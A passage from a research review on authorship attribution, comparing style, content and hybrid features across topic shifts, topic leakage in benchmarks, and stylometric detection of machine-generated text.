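Comparing EAVAE with a version that has one shared encoder in the second stage isolates the effect of separate encoders. The comparison with LUAR doesn't, because EAVAE uses a larger language model than earlier methods. The shared-encoder version scored 58.3% on HRS, which suggests that separation accounts for about 14 of the 20 points gained in the second stage. The benefit looks smaller on mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first correct result), where the first stage scored 41.2%, the shared encoder 44.5% and the separate encoders 47.3%.

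EAVAE's style vector also helped detect generated text. Given five sample texts from a generator, it averaged 93.5% on AUROC restricted to false positive rates below 1%, compared with 87.5% for LUAR.

These results challenge the claim that separating style from subject gains nothing. But EAVAE's training assumes that the two vary independently, which supporters of mixed signals deny. Better attribution also doesn't prove that the style vector is free of subject matter. The design could still suit their view, because an investigator with both vectors could give the content vector more weight when the author's usual subject is legitimate evidence and less when the author may have changed subject.

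### Explaining a match in court

An expert witness who reports that a neural network produced close vectors for two texts can't easily say why, because the network gives only a distance. Delta also gives a list of words the witness can check. Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge that such networks don't explicitly identify their features, which makes it hard to know how closely those features are tied to the training texts. A suspect's writing might match a threatening letter mainly because both discuss the same football club. Software can highlight the words that seem to have influenced a network, but Wang and colleagues warn that the highlights may not reflect how the network works.

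The objection is weaker against character n-grams. Sapkota and colleagues sorted trigrams by type partly to make attribution clear enough to non-experts to serve as evidence in criminal cases. A witness could report how much of a match came from punctuation and how much from the beginnings of words, then find those words in the text.

Researchers can also study which features of a text affect its vector. When Wegmann and colleagues grouped comments by their CISR vectors, 97% of the comments in one group lacked a final punctuation mark. Another group stood out for its type of apostrophe, which could depend on a phone or keyboard as much as on the writer. But patterns across thousands of comments don't explain a particular match, and *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) still describes both LUAR and CISR as black boxes.

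EAVAE writes explanations for particular matches, but they are weak evidence of how it reached its judgement. It learned from explanations that another language model had written for pairs whose correct labels were already known, so it may have learned to write plausible justifications. Man and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations depend on the underlying language model and may not agree with human intuition.

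Controlling what the network receives is a more reliable safeguard. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) adapted LUAR to texts in which POSNoise had already masked the topic words. The expert still can't say exactly which features produced a match, but can rule out the masked words.

Others reply that a court needs to know how strong the evidence is, even if nobody can explain every step. Wang notes that forensic text comparison converts scores into likelihood ratios. Suppose 40% of same-author pairs score at least as high as the disputed pair, but only 2% of different-author pairs do. A simple version of the ratio is 40/2, so a score this high is 20 times as likely if one person wrote both texts. The ratio depends on which pairs the expert used. If 10% of different-author pairs on the same subject score that high, it falls to 4. So in a case about two football fans, the comparison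 texts should also come from football fans.

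## Which features still identify an author when the subject changes

Someone who usually writes about football may not mention it in a threatening letter. An investigator then has to compare the letter with the candidates' known writing on other subjects, and the three views differ on what to measure. In experiments, the outcome depends heavily on whether the new subject is unfamiliar to all the candidates or is one that a candidate other than the true author usually writes about.

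### Accuracy without each family

Sari and colleagues left out each family in turn with two classifiers. One was a small neural network. The other was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each author. Each pair of figures gives the neural network first, in percentages and percentage points:

| | Legal judgments (3 authors) | Film reviews (62) | Newswire (10) | Newswire (50) |
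|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic divergence, 20 topics | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.319 | 0.328 |
| Accuracy, all features | 89.4 / 90.0 | 85.3 / 85.0 | 75.4 / 74.2 | 60.2 / 60.6 |
| Without style | −3.9 / −4.3 | −6.9 / −8.4 | −3.0 / +0.4 | −3.4 / −2.6 |
| Without content | −1.4 / +0.3 | −2.8 / −2.7 | −3.6 / −3.0 | −4.5 / −4.1 |
| Without hybrid | −0.8 / −0.3 | −2.0 / −5.3 | −3.4 / −1.0 | −1.3 / −4.7 |

The results broadly follow how much the writers' topics differed. The judges and film reviewers, whose subjects were more alike, became harder to tell apart mainly when style features were removed. For the journalists, removing content features reduced accuracy more than removing style features. Alexander Smith, for example, wrote mostly about investment and finance, and accuracy on his articles fell from 96% to 84% without content features.

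Some results don't fit this pattern. With logistic regression, accuracy on the fifty journalists fell most when hybrid features were removed, not content features. Sari and colleagues concluded that hybrid features behave like content features and help most when authors' subjects differ, yet removing them hurt accuracy most on the film reviewers. On the ten journalists, the neural network's accuracy fell by 3.0 to 3.6 points whichever feature family was removed. That collection has only 1,000 texts, so the difference between removing style and removing content is six texts at most.

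Sari and colleagues then added each family of features in turn to an existing neural model that used character n-grams. Adding style raised accuracy most on film reviews (from 94.8% to 95.9%), and adding content raised it most on both newswire collections, as they had predicted. On the judgments, adding style lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 91.1%, while adding content raised it to 91.5%. They suggest that the character n-grams had already captured the judges' styles. Each change is about three judgments out of 1,342, so chance could explain both.

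Four collections are too few to establish a rule, especially since they also differ in length and number of authors. The limit of 100 n-grams per type probably weakened the hybrid family most, because the most common character trigrams in English are largely pieces of words like "the" and "and", which carry little information about a subject. Removing a family also measures only the information that the other families can't supply. For example, a classifier without the style features can still partly detect semicolons through character trigrams.

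The more serious limitation is that nobody in these collections had to change subject. The finance reporter's test articles were also about finance. The experiment shows which features help when authors keep to their subjects, but it provides little evidence about cases like the football fan's letter.

### Holding back a subject

One way to simulate a change of subject is to test a classifier on a subject left out of its training texts. *Author Attribution Evaluation with Novel Topic Cross-Validation* (Schein, Caver and colleagues, 2010) did this with 18,862 *New York Times* articles by 15 writers on 23 subjects. The classifier used word counts without punctuation. It was right 98% of the time when it had seen every subject in training, but 73% when the test subject was new. When the new subject was theatre, accuracy was only 46%.

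Schein and colleagues warn against comparing the two averages directly. Some of the fall in accuracy reflects a shortage of training text. Jennifer Dunning, for example, wrote 1,536 of her 1,582 articles about dance, so with dance held back, the classifier had only 46 of her articles to learn from.

The earlier studies that Schein and colleagues review were too small to support firm conclusions. Corney attributed e-mails by three people with about 85% accuracy whether or not the subject changed. Madigan and colleagues studied two Usenet authors and found that word counts did poorly on new subjects, while pairs of grammatical tags were among the best features.

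### Swapping the authors' subjects

Accuracy may fall on a new subject because the classifier picked whoever usually covers that subject, or because its features never captured the author's habits well. In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung designed a task to separate these two causes, which accuracy alone can't distinguish.

Suppose four columnists write the training texts, A and B about politics and C and D about society, and then swap subjects for the test. If the classifier attributes A's article on society to B, it has made a same-group error. The subject can't explain this mistake, because B's training articles were all about politics, so the features have failed to distinguish A's writing habits from B's. If it attributes the article to C or D, it has made a cross-group error, probably because their training articles were about society.

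The actual experiment used 12 *Guardian* columnists at a time, in two groups of six, and four subjects: politics, society, the UK and world news. Altakrori and colleagues used two subjects for the swap and the other two to tune the classifier, and averaged the results over 100 arrangements of columnists and subjects. They also ran an ordinary cross-topic test, in which none of the columnists' training articles covered the subject used for testing.

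Some cross-group errors would occur even if the subject had no influence. Each columnist has five wrong candidates in the same group and six in the other, so random mistakes would produce 1.2 cross-group errors for every same-group error. The number of cross-group errors above that ratio is a rough estimate of the errors due to subject. For style features, it is 21.2 − 1.2 × 15.7, or 2.4 points.

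| Features or model | Correct | Same-group error | Cross-group error | Excess | Ordinary cross-topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 2.4 | 61.2% |
| Grammatical tag n-grams | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 2.8 | 71.0% |
| Tags and style | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% | 2.0 | 79.2% |
| Character n-grams | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 15.0 | 77.3% |
| Character n-grams, tags and style | 76.8% | 6.0% | 17.2% | 10.0 | 82.8% |
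| Word n-grams | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 20.1 | 77.7% |
| Word n-grams, tags and style | 80.3% | 7.1% | 12.6% | 4.1 | 83.3% |
| Masked text, character n-grams | 79.5% | 6.8% | 13.8% | 5.6 | 80.9% |
| The same, with tags and style | 83.1% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 2.7 | 83.2% |
| Masked text, word n-grams | 76.8% | 7.9% | 15.3% | 5.8 | 77.9% |
| The same, with tags and style | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 2.0 | 82.8% |
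| BERT, classifier | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 23.1 | 37.5% |
| BERT, one model per author | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 30.4 | 67.3% |
| RoBERTa, classifier | 39.8% | 13.1% | 47.1% | 31.4 | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa, one model per author | 57.8% | 7.1% | 35.1% | 26.6 | 70.8% |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 0 | 7.7% |

Style features and word n-grams were about equally accurate but made different errors. Attributions based on style features rarely followed the subject, but they often confused columnists within a group. Word n-grams separated those columnists well but put nearly 30% of articles in the wrong group.

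The accuracy of word n-grams also depended on how the subject changed. It was 78% when the test subject was new for everyone and 63% when the columnists swapped subjects. Words tied to the new subject do little harm if no candidate has used them before, but if another candidate has, they count as evidence for that person. Word n-grams were more accurate than grammatical tags on the ordinary test (77.7% against 71.0%) but less accurate when the columnists swapped subjects.

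Grammatical tags and style features together reached 79.6% accuracy without any subject words, which is good evidence for the style view. Adding word n-grams from masked text raised this to 83.3%, the best result in the swap. Accuracy varied by four points or more between arrangements, so small gaps in the table mean little. But adding word n-grams also helped in the ordinary test, where accuracy rose from 79.2% with tags and style to 83.3% with all three.

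BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, did worst. For the rows marked "classifier", Altakrori and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained only a final layer. For the other rows, they adapted a separate language model to each columnist and chose the one that best predicted the disputed article. Both approaches mostly failed because they relied on the subject. However, each columnist had only about 39 articles spread over four subjects, which left about ten for learning that person's writing. Networks trained on many authors who change subject might do much better.

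### Topic leakage

Even the ordinary cross-topic test may be easier than it looks, because subjects with different labels can overlap. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call this topic leakage in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*. They studied the fan fiction that PAN used in 2020 and 2021, where each story is labelled with its fandom, the film, game or series it borrows from. Random samples put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training texts and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test, or *Star Wars* in one and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* in the other. A method that has learned to associate names and places with particular authors or pairs could then still use those associations on a supposedly new subject.

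Their remedy, HITS (heterogeneity-informed topic sampling), picks a smaller set of subjects that differ as much as possible. The average embedding of a fandom's texts represents the fandom. HITS starts with the fandom that is least similar to the rest on average. It then gives every remaining fandom a leakage score:

leakage = average similarity to the chosen fandoms × highest similarity to any of them

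In HITS, each candidate fandom's score is its average similarity to the fandoms already in the set, multiplied by its highest similarity to any one of them. The candidate with the lowest score is added, and this repeats until the set is large enough. For example, if the set contains two fandoms, a candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to them has the same average as one with 0.6 and 0.6, but their scores are 0.54 and 0.36, so the second is added. Multiplying by the highest similarity penalises a fandom that nearly duplicates one already in the set.

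Sawatphol and colleagues compared a HITS set of 70 fandoms with five random sets of the same size. They tested five verification methods on each, including one that used only the less common words, a reversal of masking. The scores are averages of four measures that PAN uses:

| Method | Random fandoms | Dissimilar fandoms |
|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Text compression | 0.926 | 0.913 |
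| LUAR | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Less common words only | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2 | 0.671 | 0.648 |

The compression method, which judges two texts by how well a model of one predicts the other, scored significantly lower on dissimilar fandoms. So did the method based on less common words, while the scores for character n-grams and LUAR hardly changed. O2D2, a neural system that won PAN's 2021 competition, scored poorly here, which Sawatphol and colleagues attribute to the smaller training sets.

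Leakage can also change which method looks best. On average, compression ranked ahead of character n-grams on two of the five random sets, behind them on two others, and level with them on the fifth. With dissimilar fandoms, character n-grams had an average rank of 1.2 and compression 1.9. A researcher who used one of the two random sets that favored compression would have chosen the method that depends more on subject.

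Sawatphol and colleagues measured how stable the rankings were by correlating them across ten splits of each set into training and test texts. A value of 1 means the order was the same every time. HITS scored 0.92, compared with an average of 0.86 for the random sets. But the improvement depends on the method's setup. HITS scored 0.84 with 100 fandoms and 0.65 with vectors from LDA, the latter well below the random sets.

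HITS also leaves a good deal of subject matter for a method to use. The method that ignored common words still had an AUROC of 0.95 on dissimilar fandoms. HITS separates the training subjects from the test subjects, but two texts by one author can still share subject words. Some of the method's performance may also come from habit, since less common words include a writer's preferred adjectives and verbs.

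Character n-grams lost almost no performance in this test but did badly when columnists swapped subjects. These results are compatible because HITS makes the subjects unfamiliar, whereas the swap makes them misleading clues to the author.

Leakage makes high scores on PAN's fan fiction hard to interpret. Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, reports 98.4% accuracy on the 2021 test with a network that reads up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story, and 92.6% with 512 tokens. Longer extracts contain more evidence of the author's writing habits, but also more names and plot. Kirby did not repeat the test on dissimilar fandoms, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes to accuracy.

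### Recent tests with parallel texts

Bible translations allow a stricter control, because they express the same content in different words. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained RoBERTa to tell two English translations apart. They varied the overlap, α, between the passages that the network saw from each:

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

H(S) is the information needed to name the translation, which is one bit for two equally common translations. I(C; S) is how much of that information the passage's identity provides. Suppose the network is given ten passages from each translation, and four passages are in both sets. Those four provide no information about the translation, and each of the others identifies it completely, so I(C; S) is 0.6 bits and α is 0.4.

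| Overlap in training | Accuracy with no overlap in the test | Accuracy with full overlap in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.7% |

A network trained without overlap was highly accurate when content could help it, but did little better than chance when content could not. The network trained with full overlap was about equally accurate in both cases. Liu and colleagues also used the networks' internal vectors to try to match passages across translations. They succeeded more than 70% of the time after training without overlap and less than 10% after training with full overlap.

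This suggests that the poor results for BERT and RoBERTa in the swap came at least partly from their training texts. The same kind of network can learn to ignore content when content doesn't help during training. But two translations of the Bible are easier to tell apart than two columnists, because a translation's wording can be archaic or modern throughout.

Language models can supply parallel texts where none exist. Miralles-González and colleagues propose a method in which a model first rewrites each of two texts in a neutral style. A language model is then given the neutral and original versions of one text, followed by the neutral version of the other. The method measures how well the model predicts the second text's original version. The neutral version supplies the content, so the first text's pair should improve the prediction mainly when the two texts' styles match.

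With a 24-billion-parameter model, this method had an F1 of 68.3% on PAN's hardest topic-controlled test from 2023 and 68.7% on the one from 2024, each about four points above CISR. It scored higher on the tests without topic control, at 77.8% and 84.4%, so either some subject matter remains after the rewriting or the controlled tests are harder in other ways. STAR, a style embedding trained on social media posts, dropped more with topic control, from 79.8% to 58.0% in 2024.

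*Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) reports that the main directions of variation in an embedding called SADIRI follow style more than topic. Its evidence is that variation is distributed similarly in SADIRI and other style embeddings. This is weaker evidence than a test with controlled content, because two embeddings can have similar distributions even if they record different things or both depend on topic. *STEB* (2026) includes such controls, among them extra texts that match the others in topic but not in style.

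### Which words a language model uses

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tested words and grammar separately. For each of eight novelists, they trained a small GPT-2 language model from scratch on that novelist's books, then attributed each unseen book to the novelist whose model predicted it best. With the full text, every attribution was correct.

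Models trained only on the content words of each text reliably recognised six of the eight authors. Models trained only on function words recognised five, and models trained only on grammatical tags recognised three. The difference between the content-word and function-word models was not statistically significant, but both did significantly worse than models trained on the full text.

This supports the mixed view, but it seems at odds with the strong results for grammatical tags among the columnists. Characters' names may explain part of the difference. The tag models may also have been undertrained, because Stropkay and colleagues set a fixed target for how well each model should predict its training text. A tag model has far fewer options to choose from than a word model, so it can meet the target with less learning.

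The study includes a small test on a new subject. Models trained on the Oz books of L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson correctly attributed one non-Oz book by each author. Two books are too few to measure accuracy, but the models can't have relied entirely on Oz content.

### New genres and the passage of time

In real cases, the subject rarely changes without something else changing too. The football fan's letter also differs from forum posts in genre, and perhaps by several years. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, collected stories, reviews and forum posts by the same people on a German fan-fiction site. To limit topic leakage, they paired an author's stories only if they came from different works, reviews only if they covered different stories, and posts only if they came from different threads. Different works can still belong to one fandom, so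 this only partly controls for topic.

A version of the language model Gemma trained on reviews to verify authorship reached an F1 of 0.89 on pairs of reviews. Versions trained on stories or forum posts scored about 0.2 lower. Training on a mixture of genres gave the best results on most tests, including an F1 of 0.77 on pairs of one review and one forum post. Gemma's lead over the other methods partly reflects the amount of text, and the lead was no longer clear when every sample had 500 words and the training sets were equally small. Under those conditions, a style embedding did best on reviews and stories, and a classifier using more than 4,000 hand-made style features did best on forum posts, though the differences from Gemma weren't significant.

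Kiefer and colleagues also asked which hand-made features stay the same when a person changes genre. They defined

stability = 1 − (variation within an author across genres / variation between authors)

If one person's comma rate typically varies by 1 per hundred words between genres, and people differ from one another by 2, the stability of the comma rate is 0.5. A negative value means that the genre changes the feature more than the author does. Stability was positive for 85% of features between reviews and forum posts, but for only 48% between reviews and stories. The hundred most stable features for one pair of genres overlapped with those for another pair by between 2% and 43%. An investigator therefore can't assume that features found reliable in one study will be reliable for a different kind of text.

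The evidence of authorship was weaker still when texts were written years apart. F1 fell from 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart to 0.69 for those written nine to ten years apart. For stories and forum posts, it fell by about 0.08. People's subjects change over ten years as well as their style, and Kiefer and colleagues did not separate the two.

### Naming an author without candidates

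The most capable models no longer need samples of the candidates' writing to identify an author. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text with no web access and no list of names. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It also named the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

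These results depend on how much of a person's writing the model has seen, and they don't show whether it recognises habits or interests. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the Reddit accounts that had no earlier activity in the forum where the comment appeared, which hints at interests. But those accounts may also have been less familiar to the model overall. Desai and colleagues found that Opus correctly attributed under 2% of texts by people it described as entirely unfamiliar. Separating the two explanations would require comments by well-known users in forums new to them.

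### What remains in dispute

The swap shows that subject words alone are unreliable when a candidate may have taken up someone else's subject. It is also evidence against the claim that style features work much less well when the subject changes, at least among columnists writing for one newspaper. The claim that style features alone work best has less support, because adding vocabulary to grammar and style features improved the results. Vocabulary did the most harm when it was used without them.

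How much weight to give content then depends on how often authors change subject. The Bible experiment allows a rough calculation. The network that relied on content was 7.5 points more accurate while content remained informative (94.9% against 87.4%) and 31.4 points less accurate when it did not (55.3% against 86.7%). If content remains informative in a share p of cases, relying on it pays only when

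7.5p > 31.4(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed about 0.81. The threshold would differ for other texts, but an archivist with a newspaper's staff list may well be above it, and an investigator who suspects that someone is being framed is surely below it.

Supporters of hybrid features could answer that a good method would adjust the weight of each feature to the case. None of these recent experiments tests that with authors who swap subjects. A suitable test would use many people who have each written on several clearly different subjects, in one genre and within about a year. Researchers would choose the subjects with a method like HITS and give every system the same amount of training text. They would test each system on an author's usual subject, on a subject no candidate had covered, and on another candidate's subject. If a current model with access to both style and content matched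 the best style features on the third test and beat them on the other two, there would be little reason to discard content.

That test would still not show whether the useful content words were habits or traces of the subject. To find out, the candidate authors would have to describe the same events. A content measure that still told them apart would be detecting habits, because the subject would be identical.

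## Whether the signals that separate authors also separate generated text

TuringBench, a 2021 collection of 200,000 news articles, comes close to having every author describe the same events. Its human articles come from CNN, the *Washington Post* and the data-sharing site Kaggle, and generators wrote the rest from the same titles (*DeTeCtive*, 2024). Of its 20 "authors", 19 are generators of the time, such as versions of GPT and GROVER, and one is a human class that combines all the journalists.

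Of their three collections, Ai and colleagues found TuringBench the most varied in topic and the least varied in content, even though shared titles should have made its authors alike in topic. As fractions of the largest figure among the three collections, its distances were 1.00 for topic, 0.61 for content, 0.57 for style and 0.92 for hybrid features.

### Off-topic articles in TuringBench

Ai and colleagues suggest that some early generators could not stay on topic. In one sample, an article about Apple's stock grant to Tim Cook turns into advice on education and work experience. In another, a report on a Spanish football match becomes an account of the Manchester Arena bombing. Yet the individual phrases, such as "strong economic growth" and "stunning game", are ordinary news English. Content features count words and short phrases, so they could be similar across generators even when whole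 articles made little sense.

Drifting off topic isn't enough to produce this result, because the topic distance compares averages over thousands of articles. Suppose half the titles are about sport and half about finance. A generator that always wrote about the wrong subject would have the same topic profile as one that always wrote about the right subject, 0.5 for each, and the distance between them would be zero. For the explanation to work, the generators must have drifted toward different subjects. That is plausible, since a generator trained on encyclopaedia articles might keep returning to encyclopaedic subjects, but the four samples in the paper can't establish it.

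The topic model may instead have picked up quirks of form, as LDA did when it grouped "wanna" with "haha". For example, the sample from GROVER lacks many articles and prepositions, while the one from the generator CTRL keeps them. Ai and colleagues don't mention removing function words before running LDA. If they kept those words, a topic made up of "the" and "of" could account for more of CTRL's text than of GROVER's, regardless of subject.

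Their other figures count against this version of the alternative, because if the content features still included function words, large differences in the use of "the" should have raised the content distance, which was the lowest of the three collections. Other quirks remain possible. The hybrid distance was nearly as high as among the fifty bloggers, so the generators did differ in short strings of characters, but those strings can come from odd spellings as easily as from subject words. Some damage to the text can't explain any difference between generators, such as "p le" for "people", which appears in the samples from two of them and probably came from the preparation of the dataset.

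The drift explanation is therefore reasonable but unproven. A researcher could test it by removing the function words, rerunning LDA and comparing each generated article with the human article of the same title. If the generators drifted, those pairs would be far apart in topic. Reading the words in each topic would also show whether LDA's topics correspond to subjects.

Confirming the explanation would still show little about detection. Twenty authors, made up of one human class and 19 generators, form 190 pairs, and only 19 of those compare human text with generated text. Suppose that in one collection the human class is 0.50 from every generator and the generators are 0.10 from one another, while in a second collection these distances are 0.05 and 0.15. Both collections would get the same average score of 0.14, although detection would be easy in the first and hard in the second.

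Attribution results on TuringBench have the same limitation. Only one of the 20 authors is human, so if the classes were equally large, a method could score 95% without recognising a single human article. Ai and colleagues list accuracies for choosing among all 20, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. A classifier using Writeprints, a set of hand-made features devised for human authors, reached 49.4%, and one using trigrams reached 73.0%. The Writeprints features clearly carried over to generators, though they worked less well than trigrams.

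### Fourteen features and eight generators

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compare human and generated text directly. Their corpus, GEN, contains about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 generated ones from five domains: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Eight open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run, each wrote about 1,000 texts per domain.

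The study measured 14 style features:

- **Vocabulary:** lexical diversity, lexical density (the share of words that aren't function words), the share of long words, entropy and burstiness
- **Length and structure:** number of words, number of sentences, average sentence length and the depth of the most deeply nested sentence
- **Characters:** shares of vowels, consonants and punctuation marks
- **Readability:** two formulas that estimate how much schooling a reader needs

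None of these is the frequency of a particular word, so a subject word such as "harbour" affects them only through its length, its letters or its repetition. The list also excludes the frequencies of individual function words, which the *Federalist* study mainly relied on, so the results can't show whether "upon" or "whilst" would help to detect generated text.

Shan and colleagues standardised the features and trained a logistic regression classifier on equal numbers of human and generated texts. The classifier labelled 91.7% of new texts correctly. When they trained a separate classifier for each domain, accuracy ranged from 92.6% on scientific abstracts to 95.8% on stories.

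At a 5% false positive rate, the classifier detected 91.3% of generated texts, and at 1% it detected 80.1%. A neural detector that takes the text itself as input detected 98.7% at the 1% rate, so the classifier's 14 features miss much of the available evidence.

### Entropy and lexical diversity

Lexical diversity in this study is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, with punctuation marks counted as words. The ferry passage has 27 tokens, made up of 23 words and four punctuation marks. "The" appears three times, and "nobody" and the full stop appear twice each, so there are 23 different tokens and the ratio is 23/27, or 0.85.

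Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use over its vocabulary:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Here p₁ is the first word's share of the text, and so on for every different word. The ferry passage has an entropy of 4.43 bits. The maximum for a text of 27 tokens is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, which it reaches if no token is repeated. Joining two copies of the passage halves the diversity, to 0.43, but leaves the entropy at 4.43 bits, because every word keeps its share.

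Generated texts scored, on average, one standard deviation above the human average in entropy and two standard deviations above it in lexical diversity. The generators repeated words less within a text.

Shan and colleagues then asked which features stayed useful as conditions changed. They shuffled one feature's values among the training texts, retrained the classifier and recorded how far accuracy fell. They did this in 14 conditions: all texts together, each of the five domains and each of the eight generators. A feature's stability score is its average importance divided by the standard deviation of its importance:

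stability = average importance / standard deviation

A feature's stability is its average contribution to accuracy across conditions divided by the standard deviation. A feature worth 10, 12 and 14 points of accuracy in three conditions has a stability of 6, while one worth 0, 0 and 36 points has a stability of 0.58, although both average 12 points. Entropy and lexical diversity were the most stable of the 14 features. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 of the 14 conditions, and entropy in 12. Burstiness, which measures how unevenly a text repeats its words, ranked third when all texts were pooled, but its importance varied much more between conditions.

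The two measures are probably stable because they depend on how often words recur and hardly at all on which words they are. They can therefore be compared across texts as different as origami guides and stories about witch doctors. Shares of long words or punctuation depend more on the kind of text. The study does not explain why generated text is less repetitive, but training that rewards polished prose could be one reason.

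The result looks inconsistent with earlier work. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarises several studies that found a narrower vocabulary in generated text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts stock phrases in one generated book, including 16 uses of "despite these challenges" and more than 50 of "I began to".

Both findings can be true, because diversity within a text differs from diversity across many texts. Suppose a generator writes "a b c d" twice. Each text has a diversity of 1 (four distinct words out of four), but the two together have a diversity of only 0.5. A person writes "a a b c" and "d e e f", which have a diversity of 0.75 both separately and together. The generator's vocabulary is more varied within each text but less varied overall. A long book is more like a collection of texts, so its stock phrases can recur.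 GEN's texts are short, and the study doesn't report how varied each generator's vocabulary is across all of them.

### Controlling for length

Generated and human texts often differ in length, which affects both diversity and entropy. Longer texts usually have lower diversity, because common words recur, and higher entropy, because new words keep appearing. A difference in length alone would therefore raise one measure and lower the other, but generated texts were higher on both.

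Shan and colleagues ran three further checks:

| Check | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 14 features | 91.7% |
| Without the counts of words and sentences | 91.0% |
| Without the longest 10% of texts from each source | 91.6% |
| Shortest quarter of texts | 93.0% |
| Second quarter | 93.7% |
| Third quarter | 90.2% |
| Longest quarter | 95.3% |

The first check is weaker than it looks because a classifier can partly infer a text's length from its entropy and diversity, even without the counts. Dividing the texts into quarters by length is a better control, and lexical diversity was the most important feature in every quarter. Entropy mattered less among the longest texts. Cutting every text to the same number of words would be the best control, but the study did not do this.

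The importance figures are puzzling. In the shortest quarter, shuffling lexical diversity reduced accuracy by 45 points, from 93% to 48%, which is no better than guessing. A retrained classifier should have learned to ignore the shuffled feature and rely on the other 13, including entropy. A fall this large would make more sense if the classifier had kept its original weights. Then the figures would measure how much this classifier relied on lexical diversity, but not how well a detector could perform without it.

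### Differences between generators

Accuracy varied much more between generators than between domains. Each figure below is for a classifier trained on human texts and the texts of one generator, with the generator's size in billions of parameters:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B: 99.1% | 72B: 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: 98.8% | 120B: 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 8B: 97.8% | 70B: 95.4% |
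| Gemma 3 | 12B: 98.2% | 27B: 98.1% |

The larger model was harder to detect in three families and about equally easy in the fourth. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the GPT-OSS pair accounts for much of the apparent one.

The pattern was also different for GPT-OSS 120B, with burstiness contributing most to detection and lexical diversity contributing nothing. The classifier recognised this generator's texts more easily when it handled one domain at a time, with accuracies from 84.2% on scientific abstracts to 95.7% on stories. The features that distinguish this generator's texts may depend on the kind of text, so that no single set of weights suits all five domains.

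The prompts may be another cause of the low figure for scientific abstracts. The study's sample prompt for that domain is an instruction to rephrase the abstract of a named article. If the prompts also included the original abstract, some of the generated texts would be closer to paraphrases than to new writing.

Shan and colleagues also tested two proprietary generators, with 2,500 texts from each. Accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. Lexical diversity ranked first for Gemini-3-Flash but fourth for GPT-5.4-mini, behind the share of consonants, the share of vowels and a readability formula.

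Another of the study's experiments gives reason for caution about concluding that newer generators write more like people. To test the effect of sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a generator picks its words, the researchers had Llama 8B write 1,000 new texts at each of three settings. Temperature made little difference, with accuracy at 82.2% for the lowest setting, 80.7% for the middle one and 79.5% for the highest. But in the main experiment, which also used the middle setting, accuracy for this generator was 97.8%.

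Shan and colleagues warn that the absolute figures aren't comparable, because the temperature test used a smaller set of prompts. But a thousand texts should be plenty for fitting 14 weights, so something else about the smaller test probably made it harder. It may also have lowered the scores for the proprietary generators. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and the same number of texts for old and new generators.

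The study also did not test how well its features detect text from an unfamiliar generator. The researchers left out each generator in turn, but they tested the classifier on the other seven, to see whether the ranking of features changed. It changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, which is good evidence that no single generator produced the ranking.

*OpenTuringBench* (2025) reports tests of other detectors on an unseen model. The contrastively trained detector described in *DeTeCtive* had an F1 of 0.998, while a detector based on entropy had 0.68. This low score doesn't count against the finding from GEN, because entropy in this kind of detector usually means a language model's uncertainty about the next word, not the evenness of a text's vocabulary.

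### Grammar and register

Shuffling the words of a text doesn't change its entropy or diversity, so these measures carry no information about grammar. Most recent studies of grammar in generated text build on the linguist Douglas Biber's analysis of register, the kind of language people use in a given situation, such as conversation or a legal contract. Biber counted 67 features, including past tenses, pronouns and passives, and grouped those that tend to occur together into six dimensions. Past tenses and third-person pronouns, for example, both mark a text as narrative.

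In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts, had them continue in the same style, and compared each continuation with what the person had written next. This controls for subject and genre better than a shared title does, because the prompt contains a long sample of both.

People don't keep to exactly the same register either, so the researchers used the two halves of each human text as a baseline. On the first dimension, the second halves were 1.5 points less conversational and more informational than the first halves. The score for a model on each dimension is

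score = average difference between human and generated continuations / standard error of the difference between human halves

Most models' English continuations differed from the human ones in the same ways. They were more informational and referred to people, places and times more explicitly, where a person might write "here" or "yesterday". The models reproduced the human level of narrative fairly well, but explicit reference was the hardest dimension to match.

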